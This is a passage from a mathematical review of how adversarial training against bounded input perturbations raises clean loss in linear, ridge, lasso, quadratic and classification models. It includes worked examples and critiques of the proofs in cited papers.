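$$L(\theta) = L(\theta_0) + \sigma_x^2\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

Suppose also that the sign of the residual is uncorrelated with the features, $\mathbb{E}[x\,\mathrm{sgn}(\eta)] = 0$. To first order, this means that a small change in the coefficients leaves the average absolute error where it was. The slope of the penalty at $\theta_0$ then comes only from the factor $\|\theta\|$. It equals $2r\,\mathbb{E}|\eta|$ and points along $\theta_0$. After a shift $\Delta$ the clean loss has slope $2\sigma_x^2\Delta$, and at the robust optimum the two slopes must cancel:

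$$\Delta \approx -\frac{r\,\mathbb{E}|\eta|}{\sigma_x^2}\,\frac{\theta_0}{\|\theta_0\|}, \qquad S \approx \sigma_x^2\|\Delta\|^2 = \frac{r^2\,(\mathbb{E}|\eta|)^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

The size of the true coefficients appears nowhere in the cost. A strong relationship and a weak one lose the same absolute amount of coefficient, because the length $\|\theta\|$ has the same slope wherever it is measured. The residual, on the other hand, enters squared: halve the average absolute residual and the cost falls to a quarter. (Adding useful features does this, though under a relative budget it also gives the attacker a larger radius, a conflict that the next section takes up.)

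Deng and colleagues state this result for their relative budget $\varepsilon$, but their printed proof gets the sign of the shift wrong. It uses the sign of $y-\theta^\top x$ where the derivative of the loss with respect to the input has the opposite sign. A reader who followed the proof literally would conclude that adversarial training enlarges the coefficients. This error does not affect the final formula because the shift is squared. The proof also starts with half the squared error and later drops the factor of ½ from the expansion of sensitivity, so the final formula is correct for the full squared error but twice as large as it should be for half the squared error.

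The condition on the sign of the residual holds whenever the residual is noise independent of the features, but it can fail badly when the true relationship isn't linear. Let $x$ be standard normal and $y = x + 0.2(x^3-3x)$. The best slope is still 1, since the cubic part is uncorrelated with $x$. But lowering the slope slightly *reduces* the average absolute error, so adversarial training shrinks the slope for a second reason. The slope falls at a rate of 0.74 per unit of $r$, not the 0.30 given by the formula, and the clean loss rises six times as much.

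### A worked example

Take one feature of variance 1, a true coefficient of 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average absolute residual is $0.5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.399$. For $r = 0.1$ the formula gives a shift of 0.040 and a cost of 0.0016, while minimising the robust loss exactly gives 0.043 and 0.0019. The gap widens with the radius:

| Radius $r$ | Shift, formula | Shift, exact | Cost, formula | Cost, exact |
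|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.0064 | 0.0084 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.271 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.825 | 0.159 | 0.681 |

The formula leaves out two effects of order $r^2$. One is the term $r^2\|\theta\|^2$, which shrinks the coefficient further, by about $r^2\theta_0$. The other works against it. As the coefficient moves away from its best value the errors grow, so moving it further costs more under attack, and this holds the coefficient back by about $(2/\pi)r^2\theta_0$. The net effect is an extra shift of $0.36\,r^2\theta_0$, which as a fraction of the formula's shift is about

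$$0.46\,\frac{r|\theta_0|}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The numerator is the distance by which the attacker can move a prediction. At $r=0.1$ that distance is a fifth of the noise, and this correction predicts that the formula will miss the exact shift by 9% (it misses by 8%). By $r = 0.5$ the distance equals the noise and the formula gives little more than half of the true cost.

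So with less noise, adversarial training raises the clean loss by less, but the approximation is reliable over a narrower range of perturbation budgets, as in Deng and colleagues' first test of their formula.

### Ridge, lasso and the square-root lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso, which long predate adversarial training, also penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression minimises the clean loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$. The lasso uses $\lambda\|\theta\|_1$ instead, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In both methods the analyst fixes the strength $\lambda$ in advance, whereas in adversarial training the penalty's strength depends on the errors of the model being fitted.

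Ribeiro and colleagues found a case where this difference disappears. Suppose that every target is positive, the features average zero over the sample, the model has no intercept, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive, and their average is just the average target $\bar y$, whatever the coefficients. Up to a constant, the robust loss becomes

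$$L(\theta) + \big(r\|\theta\|_* + \bar y\big)^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The solution under an ℓ∞ attack is then a lasso solution for some $\lambda$, and under an ℓ2 attack it is a ridge solution, although no simple formula turns $r$ into $\lambda$.

This setup is unusual, since most analysts fit an intercept or subtract the mean from the targets first. Leaving the mean in makes the residuals, and hence the penalty, much larger than the noise alone would. But the resemblance does not require these conditions. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, Ribeiro and colleagues derive an approximate version that also allows negative targets. ℓ∞ attacks should also resemble the lasso because, under the assumptions of the shrinkage formula, such an attack moves every nonzero coefficient towards zero by the same amount, $r\,\mathbb{E}|\eta|/\sigma_x^2$, and the lasso likewise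 shrinks them all equally. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training and from the lasso followed nearly identical paths as the penalty grew. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the connection with ridge regression to kernel regression.

The square-root lasso is a closer relative. It minimises $\sqrt{L(\theta)} + \lambda\|\theta\|_1$, and squaring this expression, which doesn't change where the minimum lies, gives

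$$L(\theta) + 2\lambda\|\theta\|_1\sqrt{L(\theta)} + \lambda^2\|\theta\|_1^2 .$$

Squaring the square-root lasso objective gives the ℓ∞ robust loss with the root-mean-square error in place of the average absolute error. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits on the attacker. Adversarial training limits the change to each example separately, while the square-root lasso limits how much each feature can change across all examples together.

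Both methods have a practical advantage over the lasso. The best $\lambda$ for the lasso is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the analyst usually doesn't know. In adversarial training the penalty already contains the average error, so it adjusts to the noise automatically. For $p$ features and $n$ examples, Ribeiro and colleagues obtain the usual guarantee on prediction error with a radius that is proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ and to the largest feature value, and doesn't depend on the noise level. They used simulated noise to set a radius of this kind for genetic data from wheat, and the resulting model predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

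### Budgets that remove the model and budgets that leave it alone

Ridge regression never shrinks the coefficients all the way to zero, however strong the penalty. Adversarial training does so at a finite radius. With the features of all examples stacked in a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that $\theta = 0$ is a solution exactly when

$$r \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

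with the numerator in the attack's own norm. The numerator measures how quickly the clean loss falls as the coefficients leave zero, and the denominator how quickly the penalty rises. In the worked example, the population version of this threshold is $r = 1.12$. The coefficient has already dropped to 0.175 at $r=1$, so the last row of the table describes a model that attackers have nearly bullied into predicting nothing.

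At the other extreme, a model with more features than examples can usually fit every target exactly, in many different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training then picks the exact fit with the smallest dual norm, and that it does so for *every* radius up to a threshold

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\alpha^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1$. Each entry of $\hat\alpha$ has a concrete meaning. It is the rate at which the smallest possible norm would fall if the model were allowed to miss that example's target slightly. The example with the largest rate sets the threshold, since it is the first one worth missing.

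A single data point is enough to show the mechanism. Let $y=1$ and let $x$ have length 1, so that a model with coefficient vector $ax$ predicts $a$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, its robust loss at radius $r$ is $(1-a+ra)^2$. The best choice is $a=1$, an exact fit, when $r$ is below 1, and $a=0$ when $r$ is above 1. At $r=1$, every $a$ in this range gives the same loss. With 60 simulated examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. Ridge and lasso reach an exact fit only in the limit as their penalties go to zero.

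For an ℓ2 attack this has a striking consequence. Ordinary gradient descent started from zero also converges to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Below the threshold, the two kinds of training therefore produce the same model, and the measured cost on clean data is exactly zero. (How good that shared model is on new data is a separate matter, which belongs with the effects of limited data.)

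### A ridge penalty that changes during training

The link with ridge regression also holds step by step during training. It rests on an identity for two positive numbers,

$$(a+b)^2 = \min_{0<w<1}\left(\frac{a^2}{w}+\frac{b^2}{1-w}\right),$$

in which the best $w$ is $a/(a+b)$. Put $|e_i|$ for $a$ and $r\|\theta\|$ for $b$, and hold the weights fixed. What remains is an ordinary ridge regression in which some examples count for more than others. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes a solver for adversarial linear regression that uses this trick. It alternates between solving the weighted ridge problem, which has a closed-form answer, and updating the weights. A small constant in the denominators prevents division by zero when a residual vanishes.

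Sabelli found a similar structure in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each new example. The analysis assumes Gaussian features and becomes exact as their number grows. Let $q = \|\theta\|/\sqrt{L(\theta)}$ be the size of the coefficients relative to the root-mean-square error. Adversarial training then behaves like ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda = \frac{r^2 + r\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1 + r\sqrt{2/\pi}\;q}$$

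and with a learning rate multiplied by the denominator. The penalty is strong when errors are large compared with the coefficients, and it relaxes as the fit improves. In the worked example with $r = 0.1$, it is 0.83 when the coefficient is still 0.1 and 0.045 at the robust optimum. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.045$ gives a coefficient of $1/1.045 = 0.957$, which is the exact answer found earlier.

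If the features differ in variance, the final penalty shrinks their coefficients by different amounts. Along a direction in which the data has variance $v$, training keeps a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the true coefficient, so high-variance directions keep nearly all of it and low-variance directions lose most of it. These conclusions require $q$ to converge, which Sabelli assumes in the theorem and checks by simulation. No constant learning rate guarantees that each step brings the model closer to the robust optimum, and the endpoint matches the optimum only as the rate goes to zero.

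In that limit, Sabelli recovers a result for noiseless data from Xing, Zhang and Cheng's *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*. The earlier one-parameter example kept its true slope up to a radius of about 0.80, and the same threshold, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, holds for any number of uncorrelated features of variance 1. At a radius of 1, each coefficient is exactly half its true value, and from $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx 1.25$ adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero. The shrinkage formula predicts no change in the coefficients because there is no residual, so it is exact below 0.80 but useless above.

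### The curve between clean and robust loss

A model can be trained to balance its clean and robust losses. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, minimised a weighted sum of the two and varied the weight. The resulting models form a Pareto curve, on which no change of coefficients lowers one loss without raising the other. Ordinary training is at one end and adversarial training at the other. The study used the whole population, so the tradeoff comes from a conflict between the two aims and not from a shortage of data.

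Their attacker has a budget shared across the population, measured by the Wasserstein distance of order 2. The robust loss under this budget, which *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) also derives for finite samples, is

$$\big(\sqrt{L(\theta)} + r\|\theta\|\big)^2 ,$$

and every model on the curve is either a ridge solution or zero.

We can trace the curve for this loss by hand. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and shrink the true coefficient vector $\theta_0$ toward zero by a distance $s$. The clean loss is $\sigma^2+s^2$, and the robust loss is lowest at $s = r\sigma/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, provided that this is less than $\|\theta_0\|$. In the worked example with $r = 0.1$, moving from the true coefficients to the robust optimum raises the clean loss from 0.2500 to 0.2525 and lowers the robust loss from 0.3600 to 0.3570.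 Stopping halfway, at $s = 0.025$, gives three quarters of the improvement in robust loss for one quarter of the increase in clean loss. The second half adds more clean loss for less improvement in robust loss, so someone who cares about both losses should usually stop short of the robust optimum.

The conflict depends on the loss as well as the data. Mehrabi and colleagues also studied linear classifiers that separate two mirror-image Gaussian clusters, counting mistakes instead of squared errors. With uncorrelated features of equal variance and an ℓ2 attack, one classifier is best on both clean and attacked data, so the trade-off curve shrinks to a point. Multiplying all the coefficients by a positive constant changes no classification, so shrinking them neither helps nor hurts. In regression, the conflict arises because the scale of the coefficients affects the prediction. Under an ℓ∞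 attack, the conflict also occurs for classifiers, because the best direction for resisting the attack differs from the best direction on clean data.

Clean and robust losses also conflicted in a nonlinear case, where two-layer networks with random, fixed first-layer weights fitted a random quadratic function of ten inputs. Increasing the width from 250 to 1,000 hidden units lowered both losses but did not shorten the trade-off curve between them.

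### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the clean loss no longer rises equally fast in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $u$ is the unit vector along $\theta_0$, the derivation above gives

$$S \approx r^2\,(\mathbb{E}|\eta|)^2\;u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u .$$

For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the last factor is 0.53 if the target depends on their sum, so the correlation reduces how much adversarial training raises the clean loss. If the target depends on their difference, the factor is 10. The difference varies little, so predicting from it takes large coefficients relative to the signal, and an attacker exploits those large coefficients. If only one of the two features matters, the factor is 5.3.

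Mehrabi and colleagues examined correlation using ten features, where the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ was $\rho^{|i-j|}$, and randomly drawn true coefficients. By the formula, $\rho = 0.5$ multiplies the cost by 1.6 and $\rho = 0.9$ by 8.7, averaged over the direction of those coefficients. These factors hold only for very small budgets. At $\rho = 0.9$, some directions in feature space have a variance of only about 0.05. Training against a modest attack removes their coefficients entirely, and those directions then add nothing more to the clean loss.

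The experiment used a large budget, a radius of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. All the curves began at the same point because the clean optimum has the same clean and robust loss whatever the correlation. At the other end of the curves, which represents full adversarial training, both losses first rose as $\rho$ grew and then fell.

The initial rise is probably less informative than it looks. With uncorrelated features, a radius of 1 is already large enough to make the zero model the robust optimum, and its clean and robust losses both equal the mean square of the target. No robust optimum can have a higher clean or robust loss than the zero model. The mean square of the target, averaged over random coefficients, is the same at every $\rho$, so on average the curve cannot rise from this end. The rise must come from the particular coefficients drawn.

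The later fall has a more general explanation. When ten features are nearly copies of one another, a model can spread its weight evenly over them. Ten coefficients of 0.1 predict about as well as a single coefficient of 1, but their ℓ2 norm is only 0.32, so an ℓ2 attacker can move the prediction less than a third as far.

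## Adding features: when the cost rises and when it falls

In linear regression, adding a feature that helps predict the target shrinks the residual, so adversarial training raises the clean loss by less. But every new feature also gives the attacker another number to change. Which effect is larger depends on how the attack budget grows with the number of features.

### Twenty equally useful features

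Deng and colleagues first apply the linear regression formula to their relative budget, in which the radius is $\varepsilon$ times the average input norm. For $m$ uncorrelated features of variance $\sigma_x^2$ and an ℓ2 attack, the cost becomes

$$S \approx \varepsilon^2\,(\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2)^2\,(\mathbb{E}|\eta|)^2/\sigma_x^2 .$$

They prove that an estimate from finite data approaches this value as the training and evaluation sets grow. The estimate requires more evaluation data when there are more features.

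They then suppose that the target depends on $M$ independent Gaussian features, with independent standard normal coefficients, plus noise of variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. The model includes only $m$ of these features. The omitted ones act as extra noise, so the residual variance is $(M-m)\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\xi^2$ on average, and the squared average absolute residual is $2/\pi$ times that. The average length of the input is close to $\sigma_x\sqrt m$. Putting these together gives

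$$S \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma_x^2\; m\left(M-m+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right).$$

The factor $m$ comes from the attacker's growing radius and the bracket from the shrinking residual. (The printed corollary also divides by $\sigma_x^2$, because its proof takes the average length of $m$ standard normal numbers where it needs the length of the inputs. The two versions agree when $\sigma_x=1$.)

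When $M=20$ and the noise and feature variances are both 1, the increase in clean loss is proportional to $m(21-m)$, which is 20 with one feature, 80 with five, 110 with ten, 90 with fifteen and 20 with all twenty. Using the exact average length instead of $\sqrt m$ changes these values to 12.7, 72.4, 104.6, 87.1 and 19.5, so the approximation is poor only for very small models.

The cost peaks near $m = (M+\sigma_\xi^2/\sigma_x^2)/2$, so noisier targets move the peak to a larger $m$. If the noise variance in this example were above 19, the cost would keep rising up to the twentieth feature. With no noise, the cost would fall to zero at the twentieth feature, which agrees with Xing and colleagues' result for noiseless data.

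Real features are rarely equally useful, but the same reasoning applies to any uncorrelated set. For example, under a relative ℓ2 budget, an eleventh feature lowers the cost only if it removes more than one eleventh of the residual variance. If the strongest features are added first, the cost may fall from the start. A useless feature always raises the cost. For example, adding ten irrelevant features to ten useful ones leaves the best predictions unchanged but doubles the squared radius, which roughly doubles the cost.

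### The same features under a fixed radius

Deng and colleagues don't work out what happens when the radius stays fixed, but it is a short calculation. For an ℓ2 radius $r$, the factor $m$ disappears:

$$S \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\,r^2\left(M-m+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right).$$

Every added feature now lowers the cost by the same amount. Minimising the robust loss exactly at $r=0.1$, with all coefficients of size 1, gives a cost of about 0.13 with one feature and 0.008 with all twenty. The cost therefore rose under the relative budget only because the attacker's radius grew.

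This holds only for small radii, because adversarial training can't raise the clean loss by more than the features had lowered it. At a radius of 1, adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero in any model with 13 or fewer of these features. The increase in clean loss then equals $m$, so it grows with each added feature up to 13.

With a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the rise and fall return even at small budgets. Each of the $m$ coefficients moves towards zero by $r\,\mathbb{E}|\eta|/\sigma_x^2$ and adds the same amount to the clean loss, so the total is

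$$S \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\,r^2\,m\left(M-m+\frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right),$$

which is again proportional to 20, 80, 110, 90 and 20 in the example. An attacker who changes all $m$ features by $r$ moves the input an ℓ2 distance of $r\sqrt m$, so a fixed ℓ∞ radius allows about the same growth as a relative ℓ2 budget. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule: for changes of a given size per coordinate, the ℓp norm of the perturbation grows like $m^{1/p}$.

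The two budgets differ on useless features. With a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the coefficients of these features stay at zero, and adding them does not change the increase in clean loss. Weak features also add less to clean loss than the formula predicts, because a coefficient smaller than the shift towards zero stops there.

Deng and colleagues scale the radius of an ℓ∞ attack with the average size of the largest feature. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows that this size grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$ for features such as Gaussian ones. With this scaling, the increase in clean loss gains a further factor of roughly $\log m$ and peaks at a somewhat larger $m$. The paper also shows that dividing all the inputs by a constant has the same effect on the adversarial loss as multiplying the radius by that constant. The choice of how to normalise the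 data can therefore determine whether extra features appear to help or harm.

### Choosing a model by its sensitivity

Deng and colleagues propose sensitivity as "a potential new rule for model selection", alongside established methods such as the lasso. If adding features lowers sensitivity, they argue, one should include them for robustness even if they are redundant. But sensitivity does not account for how well the model predicted to begin with.

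The table shows the twenty-feature example at $\varepsilon=0.1$, with every coefficient of size 1. The last three columns come from minimising the robust loss exactly.

| Features | Clean loss, ordinary training | Increase from adversarial training | Clean loss, adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 20.08 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.51 | 16.51 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.83 | 11.83 | 16.1 |
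| 15 | 6 | 0.83 | 6.83 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 7.5 |

Choosing the model with the lowest sensitivity would mean choosing the one with a single feature, which is nearly useless. The model with all twenty features has more than three times the sensitivity, but about a sixteenth of the clean loss after adversarial training and a much lower robust loss. Clean loss after adversarial training falls with every added feature, because each one removes 1 from the ordinary clean loss, while the increase from adversarial training grows by at most slightly more than 0.1 per feature.

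(The budget here is large enough for the small-budget formula to miss a good deal. It gives an increase of 0.12 for all twenty features, less than half the true figure, and it puts the peak at 11 features when the exact peak is at 12 or 13.)

A better criterion is the sum $L(\theta_0)+S$, which is the model's clean loss after adversarial training. For someone who expects attacks, robust loss is the better criterion. For small budgets, both can be estimated without adversarial training. The adversarial influence function estimates $S$, and the ordinary clean loss plus $r$ times the average size of the input gradient estimates the robust loss. Sensitivity alone is useful mainly for choosing between models with similar ordinary clean losses.

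Deng and colleagues also suggest using the adversarial influence function to find the most adversarially robust model. Sensitivity is the wrong quantity for this, because the one-feature model in the table has the lowest sensitivity but the highest robust loss.

However, adding features doesn't always lower the total clean loss. Ribeiro and Schön constructed a case with many weak features. The target $y$ is standard normal, and each of the $m$ features equals $y/\sqrt m$ plus independent noise of variance $1/m$. A model that gives every feature a weight of $1/\sqrt m$ averages out the noise, and its clean loss is $1/m$. But an ℓ∞ attacker with radius $r$ can move its prediction by $r\sqrt m$, so as $m$ grows, its adversarial loss grows without limit while its clean loss goes to zero.

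Ribeiro and Schön used this case to study a model trained on clean data. Minimising the robust loss on the same data at $r=0.1$, as adversarial training would, gives a clean loss that rises as features are added. With 20 features the clean loss is 0.06, close to the 0.05 from ordinary training. With 100 features it is 0.28, against 0.01 from ordinary training. From 158 features onwards, all coefficients are zero at the robust optimum, and the clean loss is 1, the full variance of the target.

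The attacker's budget is again the cause. The features shrink as their number grows, which keeps the ℓ2 length of the input constant, but the attacker can still change each one by 0.1. At 100 features, 0.1 is as large as the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of the conflict between accuracy and robustness contain this mismatch between an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ2 scaling, often implicitly.

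Perturbations can also guide the choice of individual features. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) computes the worst small perturbation during training and uses it to prune features whose contribution to the prediction is unstable. Because the pruning happens while the model is fitted to the target, a feature must be both predictive and stable to be kept, which avoids the preference for useless models.

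### Adding basis functions

So far, adding a feature has meant adding an input that the attacker can change. A model can also compute new features from the inputs it already has. It then predicts $\theta^\top v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is a list of fixed transformations of $x$, called basis functions. For example, including both $x$ and $x^2$ lets a regression fit a parabola. Adding basis functions doesn't lengthen the input, so it doesn't change the attacker's radius under either convention.

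*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers built on randomly chosen basis functions, or random features. As the number of Gaussian features grew, robust accuracy rose steadily. With Laplacian features and squared error, it varied erratically. But robust accuracy doesn't measure how much adversarial training would raise the loss on clean data.

For that cost, Deng and colleagues derived an upper bound. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the basis functions with respect to the inputs, and $\lambda_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[v(x)v(x)^\top]$. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

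$$S \;\le\; \varepsilon^2(\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2)^2\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top J\|_2\cdot\mathbb{E}[\eta^2].$$

The first factor is the squared radius. The second is large when some combination of basis functions barely affects the predictions, so the clean loss is nearly flat in that direction. The factor $\|J^\top J\|_2$ is the square of the fastest rate at which the basis functions can change with the input, so steep functions raise the bound. The last factor is the mean squared residual. Deng and colleagues' conference version uses the square of the mean absolute residual instead, which is smaller and also valid if the residual is independent of the inputs. With $v(x)=x$ and uncorrelated features, that version reduces to the exact linear formula, so the bound can be tight.

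In their example, the inputs $x_j$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the model receives both $x_j$ and $x_j^2/4$ for each one. They state that, for any number of inputs, $\lambda_{\min}$ is at least 1/5 and the derivative factor is 1. The residual shrinks as the model includes more inputs, so they conclude that the bound falls.

The stated constants are wrong. With two or more inputs, $\lambda_{\min}$ is only 1/180, because the difference between two of the squared terms varies very little, and the derivative factor lies between 1.12 and 1.25. The correct bound is therefore 40 to 45 times looser than the stated constants imply. This matters less than it might seem, because both factors still hardly change with $m$.

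The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't account for the squared radius. The added features are again inputs here, so the squared radius grows like $m/3$ under the relative budget. As in the linear case, the bound falls only if the residual shrinks fast enough to compensate. The argument holds if the ℓ2 radius is fixed.

Deng and colleagues also simulated this example with 5,000 data points and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. As the model gained features, up to ten, the sensitivity tended to fall, though not at every step. If the features were equally useful and the budget were relative, we would expect the sensitivity to rise at first. The decline could mean that the first features explained most of the target, or that the simulation held the radius fixed. The paper does not give the coefficients, so we can't tell which from the plot.

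## More flexible functions: linear, quadratic and unrestricted models

Adding basis functions is one way to make a model more flexible. A flexible class might contain a function that is both accurate and robust even when a simpler class does not, and adversarial training would then raise the loss on clean data only slightly. Whether such a function exists depends on the data. We assume for now that examples are unlimited, so any remaining increase in clean loss comes from the data distribution and the model class.

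### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a classification problem in which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are each Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each of these features matches the label's sign only 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it matches the label's sign 99.9% of the time.

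Now suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This hardly affects the reliable feature, whose values are ±1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy applies to every classifier. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $19\,\delta$. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

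In the proof, the attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose reliable feature is correct. The result looks exactly like an unattacked input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. No classifier can tell the two apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs and correct in 95%, so each percentage point of clean accuracy given up on the rare group allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

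They also calculated that, on this data with slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training gives a linear support vector machine a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. Linear classifiers behaved similarly on MNIST. Ordinary training put weight even on weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose predictive power was below a certain threshold.

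### Nakkiran's reply

Nakkiran argued in 2019 that the conflict comes from model classes that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, recount the supporting result. For one particular classification problem, every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

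for some positive $\gamma$. As the clean error of a linear classifier goes to zero, its robust error must therefore go to 100%. Nakkiran's explanation was that the linear class is too rigid to include a classifier that does well on both.

A variant of the data of Tsipras and colleagues shows how a richer class of functions can help. It has no reliable feature, and each of its 1,000 features equals $y$ with probability 55% and $-y$ otherwise. The sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who changes each feature by 0.2 can move the average from about $0.1y$ to about $-0.1y$, which usually reverses the sign. A linear classifier can resist this attack by relying on a single feature, but is then right only 55% of the time. A nonlinear classifier can round each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 before averaging. Rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so this classifier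 is right 99.9% of the time with or without the attack.

Rounding doesn't help with the Gaussian features, because a shifted Gaussian value is just as plausible as an unshifted one. So extra flexibility helps only when a classifier can detect a difference between attacked inputs and genuine inputs of the other class. Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers all classifiers.

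A common assumption is that such a difference exists for photographs, because people still recognise the altered images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a classifier as robust as a person might have to be less accurate. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them.

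### Linear against quadratic regression

For regression, Deng and colleagues compared two classes directly. Earlier experiments had suggested that the cost of adversarial training first rises and then falls as capacity grows, and they wanted a theoretical account. Their linear class contains the functions $\beta^\top x$, and their quadratic class contains $\beta^\top x + x^\top A x$, which adds all squares and products of the inputs. The truth is

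$$y = \beta_1^\top x + (\beta_2^\top x)^2 + \text{noise},$$

with $m$ independent Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For inputs of variance 1, their theorem has two parts. The linear model has the higher sensitivity if

$$\big(\|\beta_2\|^2 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\big)^2 > (1+2m)\,\tfrac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2,$$

and the quadratic model has the higher sensitivity if

$$\big(\|\beta_2\|^2 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma\big)^2 < (1+m-2\log m)\,\tfrac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2 .$$

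Both statements allow for an error that vanishes as the data grows.

The first part describes strong curvature, and its conclusion is sound. A linear model leaves the curved part of the truth in its residual, so its cost keeps growing with the curvature. The quadratic model's residual is only the noise. Its cost stays below a fixed limit however large $\beta_2$ becomes, so for strong enough curvature the linear model must cost more. (The printed threshold is less trustworthy. The upper bound behind it divides by the largest curvature of the clean loss where it should divide by the smallest.)

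The second part fails. Suppose first that the truth is exactly linear, so that $\beta_2 = 0$. The condition then reduces to $m > 2\log m$, which is true for every $m$. But the two classes now have the same clean optimum, and its predictions have the same slope everywhere. The quadratic model's extra terms therefore don't help against the attack, so both models shrink in the same way and their clean losses rise by the same amount. The theorem's error term just about allows for equal rises, but the lower bound used in the proof does not. With ten inputs, that bound is at least 8.5 times the actual rise in the quadratic model's clean loss.

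The bad bound comes from two mistakes in the proof. First, the attack pushes the coefficients in a different direction for each example, and these pushes partly cancel. The proof uses the average length of the pushes as a lower bound on the length of the combined average push, which can be much shorter. Second, the proof divides by the smallest curvature of the clean loss, but a lower bound requires dividing by the largest.

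### When the linear model really is cheaper

A linear model can still have the lower sensitivity, as a case with two inputs shows. Let

$$y = a x_1 + q x_2^2 + \text{noise},$$

with standard normal inputs, $a > 0$, no intercept in either model and a small ℓ2 radius $r$. For the linear model, the formula from linear regression still applies, because the residual $q x_2^2 + \text{noise}$ is the same at $x$ and $-x$ and its sign is therefore uncorrelated with the inputs. The cost is $r^2$ times the squared average absolute residual. For small $q$, this gives

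$$\frac{S_{\text{linear}}}{r^2} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2 + \frac{6}{\pi}q^2 .$$

The quadratic model's residual is only noise, but the slope of its predictions is $(a,\, 2q x_2)$, which varies with the input. Adversarial training lowers the average length of this slope, $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{a^2+4q^2x_2^2}$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the rates at which this average grows with $a$ and with $q$. Weighting them by the inverse curvature of the clean loss gives

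$$\frac{S_{\text{quadratic}}}{r^2} = \frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2\Big(A^2 + \tfrac38 B^2\Big).$$

The factor 3/8 comes from the squares $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, whose mean product is 1 because neither has mean zero. (Deng and colleagues leave this term out of their curvature matrix, which would make the factor 1/3.) For small $q$, $A$ is about $1-2q^2/a^2$ and $B$ is about $4q/a$, so

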